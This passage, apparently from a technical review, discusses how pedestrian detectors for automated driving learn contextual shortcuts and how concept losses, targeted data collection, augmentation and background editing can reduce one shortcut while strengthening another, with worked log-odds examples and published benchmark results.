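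Distant pedestrians are too small for their parts to be labelled usefully. With the camera from the traffic-cone example, a pedestrian's head is only about 4 pixels high at 50 metres. In a layer that summarises patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the patch containing the head mostly covers other things. If an annotator marks a head there, the network can lower the concept loss by inferring the head from the pavement and the general shape, so the loss would strengthen the reliance on context that it was meant to weaken. The team should leave out the concept loss for parts below a minimum size.

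Schwalbe's study found that networks represent body parts in much the same way across the person sizes it tested, but this may not hold for distant people. She discarded very small people and could estimate size for only about 46 per cent of the annotations. Her smallest size category began at a fifth of the image. In a driving frame 1,024 pixels high, with the same camera, a person fills at least a fifth of the height only within about 8 metres.

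Her size estimates also assume a standard body 1.7 metres tall, with proportions taken partly from drawing manuals and archaeologists' formulas for long bones. These assumptions will fit children and wheelchair users poorly. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid raise the same concern about rules, which may contain anatomical assumptions and so lead to unfair safety guarantees.

How much harm a rule does depends on its direction. "A head belongs to a person" can only add evidence that someone is there, whereas "a person has two legs" counts against a wheelchair user, a person with an amputation, someone in a long robe, or a parent whose legs are behind a pushchair. A bottleneck built on the wrong list of parts could systematically cause the kind of misses that Hagn found with sitting and kneeling people.

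Adding "wheelchair", "crutch" and "pushchair" to the list helps if the training images contain enough of them. But a wheelchair is not part of the person, and a detector that learns to expect one has learned new context. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that no label in the dataset breaks, but this filter cannot catch a rule that fails only for people missing from the dataset. If nobody in the recordings uses a wheelchair, "every pedestrian has a visible leg or a hidden one" passes the filter.

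## Collecting real scenes that break the correlation

Concept losses and rules can't help with people or places that are missing from the training data. Targeted data collection fills these gaps with real scenes, which a team can find in existing recordings, record on new drives, or stage. A real photograph of a person on a motorway lane has none of the cut edges, rendered look or misplaced shadows that pasted or simulated images can have. But such scenes are rare, which is why the detector learned the correlation, so finding enough of them takes a lot of driving.

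### What safety engineers asked for

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at Bosch recommend that developers first list the factors that vary where the car will drive, such as weather, road types and objects, along with tolerances in the camera's mounting and the ageing of the sensor. After recording, developers check how often each variation occurs. Because no such list covers everything in the pixels, the team also recommends searching the raw data for gaps, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers.

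The team has to count pairs of factors as well as individual ones. A dataset can contain many pedestrians and many motorways but no pedestrians on motorways, and separate counts would not reveal that gap.

In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger of Valeo and Volkswagen treat the dataset specification as one of the causes of a network's weaknesses that developers can influence. They knew of no solid way to measure how much of the possible input a dataset covers, or how densely. Hagn's boundary around rendered pedestrians was a later attempt to do this, but it was limited to ten factors.

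In their revised list of fourteen concerns, Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify a driving environment completely, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. The collected data therefore has to include details that nobody listed, which they expect to come more from varied real-world recordings than from a test track or a simulator. They also warn that adding data for underrepresented cases may change performance on other cases.

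### A public dataset checked against its requirements

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, started from the safety goal that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They assumed a speed of 60 kilometres per hour, which requires the detector to recognise people from 50 metres away. From this they derived fourteen requirements for the data, grouped under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then checked whether JAAD, a public set of videos recorded from cars, suited a planned use on British roads in daylight.

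| Requirement | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|
| Types of crossing found on UK roads | Recordings from North America and Eastern Europe only |
| Types of pedestrian who use UK crossings | Children and a man pushing a buggy, but nobody with a disability or an umbrella |
| Enough variety in weather and light | Snow and rain, but no fog and no low sun |
| Enough variety in distance | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
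| Comparable numbers for each relevant feature | No control over the numbers in a public dataset |

Their detector, trained on JAAD, had an average miss rate of 29 per cent for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They concluded that JAAD was insufficient for this use and that filling most of the gaps would require new recordings or synthetic images.

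To keep the scenario simple, they also assumed that people cross the road only at the crossing. The specification would therefore allow a dataset that meets all fourteen requirements but shows no one elsewhere on the road, and a detector trained on it could learn the shortcut that people in the road stand on crossings. Giunchiglia and colleagues left this assumption out of their rules.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the number of combinations

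Requirements of this kind have since appeared in an international specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises its requirements for developers, who must define a life cycle for their datasets, analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and be able to revise the data when weaknesses appear in use. The data requirements in this summary do not mention backgrounds or co-occurring objects.

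His example is a traffic sign detector whose requirements include obtaining images of "each viable combination" of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if each of the 43 classes of sign needs its own set. The dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, but most of the others could still have only one image or none. Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so the developers in the example add synthetic images.

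The six features also leave out where a sign stands. Adding six kinds of surroundings would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 10,368. Since a team can't collect them all, it should start with the ones where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### The collection loop

For the motorway case, the team

1. names the missing combination, here a person on a motorway lane in any posture;
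2. writes a trigger, which is a rule that picks out likely frames, or a search query;
3. runs it on recordings from its fleet, or stages the scene;
4. checks the candidates by hand and labels the correct ones;
5. retrains the detector;
6. tests it on scenes of the same kind from other places and days.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this loop that the industry calls a data flywheel. Developers identify wrong predictions and labelling errors in production, correct the labels, retrain the model and deploy it again. The loop also includes automated selection with vision-language models, which could let a team search recordings with a one-sentence description. Willers and colleagues recommend retraining in a data centre because a car has little computing power to validate a new version of the network. The car then receives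 the new version through a software update or at a workshop.

The most important choice is which combination of object and context to collect. If the team asks for "pedestrians at night", the detector may get better at night, but the new images will show people on pavements and crossings, so the detector will still treat the carriageway as evidence that no person is there.

Suppose the missing scene occurs once in 50,000 frames and the team wants 2,000 examples. The team would have to scan 100 million frames with a trigger that finds every case, or 200 million with one that finds half. If 5 per cent of the frames the second trigger flags are correct, people have to check 40,000 frames. To reach that precision, the trigger can wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 5,300. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have to check about 202,000 frames.

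This calculation counts every frame as a separate example. The camera in the scenario of Gauerhof and colleagues records 30 frames a second, so a person in view for four seconds appears in 120 nearly identical frames. The 2,000 examples could show just 17 people. To collect 2,000 separate encounters, the team would have to scan 24 billion frames, or about 222,000 hours of driving. A thousand cars, each driving an hour a day, would need more than seven months to record that much. People would still make 40,000 checks if they looked at one frame from each flagged clip.

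The team can estimate how many scenes its trigger missed by running a second trigger that works differently. Suppose the first finds 2,000 scenes, the second finds 1,000, and 500 of these are the same. The first trigger found half of the second's scenes, so it probably found about half of all scenes, which puts the total at about 4,000. If both triggers miss people in dark clothing, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

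Staging scenes is cheaper, and some scenes can't be recorded safely any other way. But a test track has little of the unplanned variety that Abrecht and colleagues want, and recordings of one mannequin on one strip of asphalt are closer in variety to footage of 17 people than of 2,000. The team should vary the site, clothing and posture between recordings, and film each site without the mannequin.

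The frames that reviewers reject are useful too. Many of the 38,000 false hits will show something on a lane that looked like a person, such as a cone, a lost tarpaulin or a shadow. If the training set includes some of these frames, the detector is less likely to learn that any unusual shape on a motorway is a person.

### What a trigger overlooks

In active learning, a team uses the current model to help choose which images people label next. A common rule is to pick images on which the model is uncertain. Willers and colleagues recommend analysing such cases even when the prediction was right, because it may have been right by luck.

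This rule is weak against shortcuts, because a detector that relies on one can be wrong and confident. In the invented motorway example from the first section, the detector gave the missed person a probability of 17 per cent, which has an entropy of 0.65 bits, where 1 bit means complete uncertainty. If the lane counted ten times as strongly against a person, the probability would fall to 2 per cent and the entropy to 0.14 bits. The stronger the shortcut, the less likely the rule is to select the image, because the missed person's score becomes much like that of empty road.

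Sämann and colleagues also note that networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes assign high confidence to false predictions. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that networks with a common type of activation function can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. Better calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence to match how often it is right, would make uncertainty estimates more useful, but the confidence of a network calibrated on ordinary streets can still be wrong on motorways.

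A trigger should therefore also use evidence from outside the camera detector. For example, it can flag frames in which a laser scanner measures a human-sized object on the road but the detector reports nothing, or in which the driver brakes hard for no visible reason. If the detector finds a person at 15 metres, the software can also mark that person in earlier frames where the detector missed them. This supplies examples of distant people with hardly any manual work, but it can't find people the detector misses at every distance.

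A search with a vision-language model may work worst on the images the team needs. Mohammad and Younis found that these models report objects that are absent but that the scene suggests, so they may also miss a real person where the scene suggests nobody.

Willers and colleagues argue that developers can find unknown problems only by chance, and so also need randomly collected field data. But random sampling can't fill a known gap when the missing scene is rare, because a scene that occurs once in 50,000 frames would appear 0.8 times on average in a random sample of 40,000. A team could use a small random sample to look for failures it had not thought of, and spend the rest of its labelling budget on frames collected by triggers.

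### How much a few real scenes can change

In the running example, adding 2,000 collected examples of pedestrians on the carriageway would weaken the evidence against a person there from 50:1 to about 3:1, as random pasting did. But if those examples show only 17 different people, the network can memorise them and treat everyone else on a carriageway as before.

Willers, Sämann, Abrecht and their colleagues propose measures but do not test them on a detector. Gauerhof and colleagues found the gaps in JAAD but did not retrain their detector. The closest evidence for collecting real scenes comes from two results. Fewer than 500 web photographs greatly improved Huang and Ramanan's detector on precarious scenes, and 240 counterexamples more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a classification task.

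Neither experiment shows whether collected scenes make a driving detector rely less on context. Recall on rare scenes can rise because the detector has learned what a lying person looks like, even if being in a lane lowers its confidence in a person as much as before. To separate the two effects, a team could train one detector with 2,000 collected frames and another with 2,000 additional ordinary frames, then run the same paired test on both. The test would move standing pedestrians onto a motorway, so an unfamiliar posture could not explain the result.

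The team also needs separate test sets. Willers and colleagues advise recording test data on different days and in different places from the training data, and keeping consecutive video frames in the same set. They caution against adding rare scenes to the test set for general performance, because it would no longer measure performance in ordinary driving. Rare scenes therefore need their own test set. Because developers tune a network to any test set they use repeatedly, each round of the loop should also include some scenes not yet used for testing.

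Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that finds near-duplicate images in training and test sets by comparing compact fingerprints of them. Other researchers tried it on two driving datasets. It should catch neighbouring frames but may not recognise the same street in another season, so the team also needs to split its data by location.

### Cameras, places and seasons as cues

Collected scenes often come from a single source, such as a test track, one winter drive or a prototype with a newer camera. If that source supplies nearly all the examples of people on a carriageway, the detector can learn a separate rule for it, as it can for rendered images. It could identify the source by a guard rail, a snowy verge or differences that humans can't see.

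*Invisible Shortcuts* tested this in image classification. The team assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied the share of images saved with their class's setting. As that share grew, a ResNet-50's features revealed more accurately how an image had been compressed, and its predictions depended more on compression. Accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably only when the correlation was strong. On test images compressed in the same way as the training images, accuracy rose. A driving team that tested only on images from the same source as its training data would therefore see an improvement.

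The networks had also become better at recognising properties that the team had not manipulated, including resizing, lens aperture and the maker of the camera. A second experiment used the natural correlation between subject and camera settings in captioned photographs from the web. The team built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with a weak, average or strong correlation. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most easily misled by the camera and the worst at recognising the subject.

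These results come from photographs of single subjects and web images, so the size of the effect in a driving detector is unknown. But they cast doubt on the common check of comparing camera resolution, because cameras with the same resolution can differ in compression and sharpening. Gauerhof and colleagues accepted JAAD's cameras because their resolution was compatible with that of the car's camera, and Hawkins accepts a different camera in his example partly because the images have the same resolution.

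Weather can be equally hard to separate from place. In JAAD, Gauerhof and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 39 per cent for small, unobstructed pedestrians in snow, against 47 per cent for all conditions. This is weak evidence that snow makes people easier to detect, because the snow images cover only five locations, most of them come from one, and the snow is lying on the ground rather than falling.

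Stronger image augmentation during training can weaken camera cues. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, combining random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to processing and camera settings. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Blurring alone had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings. In training images for a driving detector, blur also destroys detail in distant pedestrians, who are only a few pixels wide.

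Abrecht and colleagues point out that using several types of camera and mounting positions can act as a natural form of augmentation, if developers do it carefully. It is important that each camera records both the rare scenes and ordinary traffic, with and without people. A manufacturer that changes its camera faces the problem again, and Sämann and colleagues describe recording new training data for a changed sensor as extremely costly.

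To measure reliance on the camera, a team can mount the old and new cameras side by side on one car and count the pedestrians that the detector finds in each camera's images. The scene is almost identical, so a large difference suggests that the detector relies on the camera. Lower image quality could also cause a difference, so the team should repeat the test with a second detector trained on ordinary scenes from both cameras.

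## When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A method that removes one shortcut can introduce another, such as a cut edge, an inpainted patch, the look of rendered images or the quirks of one camera. It also leaves some existing shortcuts in place. For example, replacing the background does not change a pedestrian's position and size in the frame. The detector may then rely more on those cues and miss people in unusual positions whom it used to find.

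### A car, a background and a cow

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, an image classification dataset with two shortcuts, the background and a smaller object beside the car. Each image is a composite of a car in the centre, a photographed scene behind it and the object to its right. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a van. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country scenes include forest and field roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

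In the 8,000 training images, the background matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time. The object also matches it 95 per cent of the time, independently of the background. Both are mismatched in only 20 images, or 0.25 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6 per cent on test images weighted to match the training mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues call these differences gaps and compared how more than a dozen training methods changed them.

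The table converts some of the reported gaps back into accuracy, in per cent.

| Training method | Weighted as in training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 77.4 |
| EIIL, first model trained for one epoch | 95.5 | 91.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
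| EIIL, first model trained for two epochs | 95.5 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 45.9 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Group DRO requires labels that show which training images break a shortcut. With labels only for the background, the background gap shrank to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew to 26.9. With labels only for the object, the object gap almost vanished, but the background gap doubled to 31.4. A driving team that has labelled road surfaces but not positions in the frame also has labels for only one of its shortcuts.

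EIIL does not need group labels. It trains a first model briefly and uses it to sort the images into groups. The result depended on when the first model stopped training. After one epoch, its predictions agreed with the background in 82.6 per cent of images and with the object in 60.6 per cent, so the groups mostly captured the background. By the second epoch, both figures were about 71 per cent. When the first model stopped at this point, EIIL reduced the object gap but made the background gap worse than in ordinary training.

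CutMix, a general augmentation that pastes rectangles from one image into another, did the most damage. In classification, it also splits the label between the two images in proportion to the area each contributes. A pasted rectangle of empty alley then counts toward the "urban car" label, which may explain why the classifier learned to rely on backgrounds.

Some of the reported shifts are too small to mean much. Li and colleagues count any increase over ordinary training as an amplified shortcut, including the background shortcut's rise from 15.3 to 16.0 points after training on the factual and counterfactual images of Chang and colleagues. These figures are averages over six runs with no reported spread, so it is safer to say that this method removed the object shortcut and left the background shortcut about the same.

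Last Layer Ensemble, the team's own method, did best because its training images alter both cues. Some have backgrounds swapped between the two types of car, and others have objects swapped. The method trains one final layer on each of these two sets and a third on unaltered images. Another small classifier estimates which kind of image it is given and weights the three outputs to match. The method needs masks and a list of the shortcuts in advance. Its training images also share the cut-and-paste look of the test images, as AutoBackSwap's do on Waterbirds.

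The team also looked for shifts from one shortcut to another in real photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Retraining the last layer on images with replaced backgrounds narrowed the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Plausibly, the retrained model relied more on the watermark because it lies over the carton and remains when the background changes. The evidence is thin, though, because the 6-point difference amounts to three of ImageNet's 50 test images of cartons. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy slightly less than it had before retraining.

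### A sum of log-odds

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a theory of when such shifts happen. It uses a simple linear model with one core feature and several shortcuts, which are independent of one another once the label is fixed. The motorway example in the first section made the same assumption when it multiplied the odds from the body and the lane, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

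If a cue agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images, its strength is

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

A cue that agrees half the time has strength 0, and one that agrees 90 per cent of the time has strength 2.2. For an image whose core feature is intact, the score is

core strength + strengths of the matching shortcuts − strengths of the reversed shortcuts,

and the classifier is right if the score is positive. A shortcut is reversed when it points to the wrong label. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns exactly these weights, because they give the true probability of each label and so the lowest loss.

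Making a cue uninformative, for example by choosing every background at random, brings its agreement to 50 per cent and its strength to 0, so it drops out of the sum. Suppose the core has strength 1.0, the background 1.5 and a co-occurring object 1.8. The table gives the score for each combination.

| Cues randomised in training | Nothing reversed | Object reversed | Background reversed | Both reversed |
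|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −2.3 |
| Background | 2.8 | −0.8 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Object | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With only the object reversed, the ordinary classifier scores 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.8 = 0.7 and is right. Neutralising the background lowers the score to 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the classifier is wrong. The core outweighed the object only when combined with the background. In general, neutralising a cue makes the classifier fail on a group if the cue matched there and the group's score was positive but no larger than the cue's strength.

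The worst group still improves, from −2.3 to −0.8. It always does, because every remaining shortcut is reversed in that group, so each one removed is one less counting against the core. Its accuracy can't fall but may not rise, and in this example it stays at zero until both cues are neutral. A team that reported only worst-group accuracy would see no change after randomising the background and would miss that another group had gone from right to wrong.

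Neutralising every shortcut is not always necessary. If the core had strength 2.0, randomising the object would be enough, because the remaining shortcut, the background, would be weaker than the core at 1.5. Starting with the strongest shortcut reaches this point with the least effort.

Full coverage of the shortcuts also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. At a core strength of 1.0, the core agrees with the label in only 73 per cent of cases, so a classifier that uses only the core is right that often. One that uses all three cues is right about 90 per cent of the time on data like its training set. Distant pedestrians pose a similar problem because their bodies supply little evidence.

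### A wider gap without a stronger cue

In the worked example, the object's strength is always 1.8, so reversing the object changes the score by 3.6 whether or not the background contributes to the score. Before the remedy, reversing the object lowers the score from 4.3 to 0.7, and the answer stays right. After the remedy, it lowers the score from 2.8 to −0.8, and the answer changes.

A paired test that counts misses would therefore show a new reliance on the object, while one that records scores would show none. The new misses are real either way, but the right repair depends on how far the score moves. If it moves no further than before, stronger core features might be enough. If it moves further, the detector has given the cue more weight, and the team has to weaken the cue itself.

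The second case can arise when two cues duplicate each other, which the theory excludes by assuming that cues are independent. Suppose pavement and a position at the side of the frame occur together in every training image and jointly add 3.0 to the score for "pedestrian". The loss is the same however the network divides the 3.0 between them. If it gives each 1.5 and the team then randomises the pavement, the network can recover the lost evidence by doubling the contribution of position to 3.0. Street scenes contain many such pairs, so the simple theory probably understates the risk there.

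### Counterexamples weaken a cue gradually

Most teams add counterexamples to a dataset instead of randomising a cue completely. If a cue agrees with the label in 99 per cent of 10,000 images, its strength is 4.6. Adding 421 counterexamples lowers the agreement to 95 per cent and the strength to 2.9. Adding another 421 lowers the strength only to about 2.4, and reaching 0 takes 9,800 in all.

Partly reducing a shortcut can still help. A reversed shortcut of strength 4.6 outweighs a core feature of strength 3.5, but one of strength 2.9 does not. However, each further reduction has a greater downside, and a second shortcut may undo the gain. If another shortcut of strength 1.0 is also reversed, the two total 3.9 and outweigh the core feature.

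Mixing edited and unedited images has the same effect, as the earlier example of replacing half the backgrounds showed. In simulations with half of the inputs edited, Alavi found only 35 per cent of the predicted losses in single groups. Editing only half of the images therefore gives up some of the benefit but avoids some of the harm.

### Edits that alter the object

The theory also covers faulty edits. A background replacement may cut off a pedestrian's legs, or a generative editor may repaint the pedestrian as a bin, while the label stays the same. An automatic checker catches only some of these edits, and each one it misses trains the network to rely less on the pedestrian's body when predicting the label.

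Let p be the share of training images in which the core agrees with the label, and R the summed strength of the shortcuts that remain. All groups stay correct as long as the share of faulty edits is below

(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. With a core of 2.0, p is 88 per cent. If the team has randomised the object and left the background at 1.5, the limit is about 8 per cent. If it has randomised the background and left the object at 1.8, the limit is about 3 per cent. With both neutral it is 50 per cent. A team that has dealt with only one of several shortcuts thus needs the most accurate edits.

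The limit also shrinks when one class is rare. With full coverage and a nearly perfect core, it equals the share of the rarer class. This could matter for a detector, because only a tiny fraction of locations contain a pedestrian. Detectors usually reweight or subsample the empty locations during training, which should raise the limit, but nobody has worked out by how much.

The effect is worse when the training data contain no exceptions and training continues until the network fits every image. In a simulation with 1,000 images, one faulty edit was enough to drive worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to faulty edits.

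Regularisation against shortcuts can weaken the core even when the edits are sound. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that it sometimes suppresses causal features along with spurious ones. If the core's contribution to the sum drops from 2.0 to 1.4, it no longer outweighs a remaining background contribution of 1.5.

### The procedure and its tests

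Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate and Learn. The team

1. proposes possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark;
2. applies them to held-out images and discards those that an automatic checker rejects;
3. measures how far each kind of edit moves the model's score, and keeps the kinds that move it more than harmless edits such as flips and crops do;
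4. inspects 50 accepted edits of each kind and drops the kind if too many altered the object;
5. retrains on edited images and repeats the steps until no edit stands out.

The third step uses scores because counting changed answers can miss shortcuts that compensate for each other. If the core feature contributes 1.0 to the score and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, reversing either shortcut leaves a score of 1.0, so the answer stays right. Reversing both gives −0.6, which makes the answer wrong. In a test with eight shortcuts, the counting version found none in three of five runs, while the score version found all eight.

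The tests on deep networks mostly agree with the theory. In one, a ResNet-18 learned to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues, including a tint and a border, that each matched the label 95 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the network scored 99.2 per cent on similar images but 0 per cent in the worst group. Randomising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9 per cent, close to the roughly 73 per cent achievable from the animals alone. When Alavi randomised a cue that had matched the label and left another reversed, accuracy on those images fell by 32.7 points on average.

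Contrary to one prediction, groups whose reversed cues were already neutral lost 8.5 points instead of staying the same. The network misidentified the animal itself in these images, and the matching shortcuts had been correcting its answer.

Another test checked whether reducing a network's reliance on some shortcuts also reduces its reliance on others. The images contained eight cues, and randomising four of them in training lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on test images where only the other four were reversed. A driving team therefore can't expect a detector trained on new backgrounds to ignore position as well.

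The shifts were smaller in more realistic images. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was reversed. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was reversed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the background randomised, 85.8 with the watermark randomised and 98.2 with both cues neutral. Faulty edits lowered accuracy more. With only the background randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the images showed the wrong kind of bird.

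The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Exact edits use the layers that make up the benchmark's images. For generated edits, a language model identifies the shortcuts by comparing images that are hard for the classifier with easy ones, and an image editor makes the edits.

| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 66.5 | 20.0 |
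| Deep Feature Reweighting, with group labels | 92.2 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0 | 98.2 | 94.1 |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0 | 78.9 | 72.0 |

The exact edits are close to a best case, because the training and test images are built the same way. The generated edits are nearer to what a driving team could do, but they perform worse than Deep Feature Reweighting on all three benchmarks. They rarely damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 per cent of those the checker accepted changed the type of background. On UrbanCars, the editor repainted the whole scene and removed the co-occurring object along with the background, so the second shortcut weakened partly by accident. On CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the generated edits did no better than ordinary training.

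An editor that followed text instructions redrew the object in 75 to 81 per cent of the images, and the checker still accepted many of them. Protecting the object by inpainting only outside its mask reduced the share of accepted edits with an altered object to about zero.

Alavi discloses using AI assistants to help develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, and another AI review to check the proofs for errors. Readers can check the additive rule by hand, but others need to replicate the experimental figures.

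### What a driving detector might turn to

No published study appears to have tested a driving detector for this effect, so applying these results to one is an inference. The sum probably carries over in outline, since a detector also combines evidence from the body, the surface and the place in the frame. But the threshold differs, because a classifier with two labels is wrong as soon as the score is negative, whereas a detector that keeps boxes above 25 per cent confidence accepts scores down to −1.1. The group at −0.8 in the worked example would have a confidence of 31 per cent, just above the detector's threshold.

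Removing background cues can cause false detections as well as misses. A human-height post on a motorway has the size and position of a person, but the motorway background makes the model less likely to detect a pedestrian. If a team randomises backgrounds in training and changes nothing else, size and position may be enough to trigger a pedestrian detection, and the car may brake for the post.

When a detector can no longer use the background as a shortcut, it is most likely to rely more on position in the image. Swapping backgrounds between frames from the same camera leaves position as informative as before. Position also provides much of the same information as the pavement, and this overlap allows reliance to shift from one to the other.

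The next shortcut is apparent size combined with position. On a flat road, a standing person's height in pixels is nearly a fixed multiple of the distance in the image from their feet to the horizon, about 1.1 for a person 1.7 metres tall and the camera from the traffic-cone example. Someone lying 20 metres ahead might be 0.4 metres high and appear 20 pixels tall, while a standing person would appear 85 pixels tall. A detector that can no longer use the pavement as a cue and relies more on this ratio would find an upright pedestrian on the motorway but could become worse at finding one lying on the ground.

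It is more doubtful that replacing backgrounds makes a network rely more on texture. It could, because the patterns of clothing and skin stay with a person when the background changes, so the network might learn to recognise people by fabric more than by shape. But in the ImageNet experiments of Li and colleagues, replacing backgrounds slightly reduced the accuracy lost on images with altered texture. Training on altered textures did strengthen the background shortcut, but only slightly, widening the background gap from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

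A team can look for these shifts by testing combinations of cues instead of one cue at a time. Three cues, such as posture, height and location, give eight groups if each can be usual or unusual. One group would be upright people of normal height in the middle of a motorway lane. Testing all eight groups before and after retraining would show which ones the model detects less well, and recording confidence scores as well as misses would show whether it relies more on any cue.

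Randomising all three cues together would protect every group but discard evidence the model needs to detect distant pedestrians. A compromise is to vary the surface and sideways position together while keeping height consistent with distance, as suggested for pasted pedestrians. People lying or sitting need their own examples in the same scenes, because the height rule makes them harder to detect.
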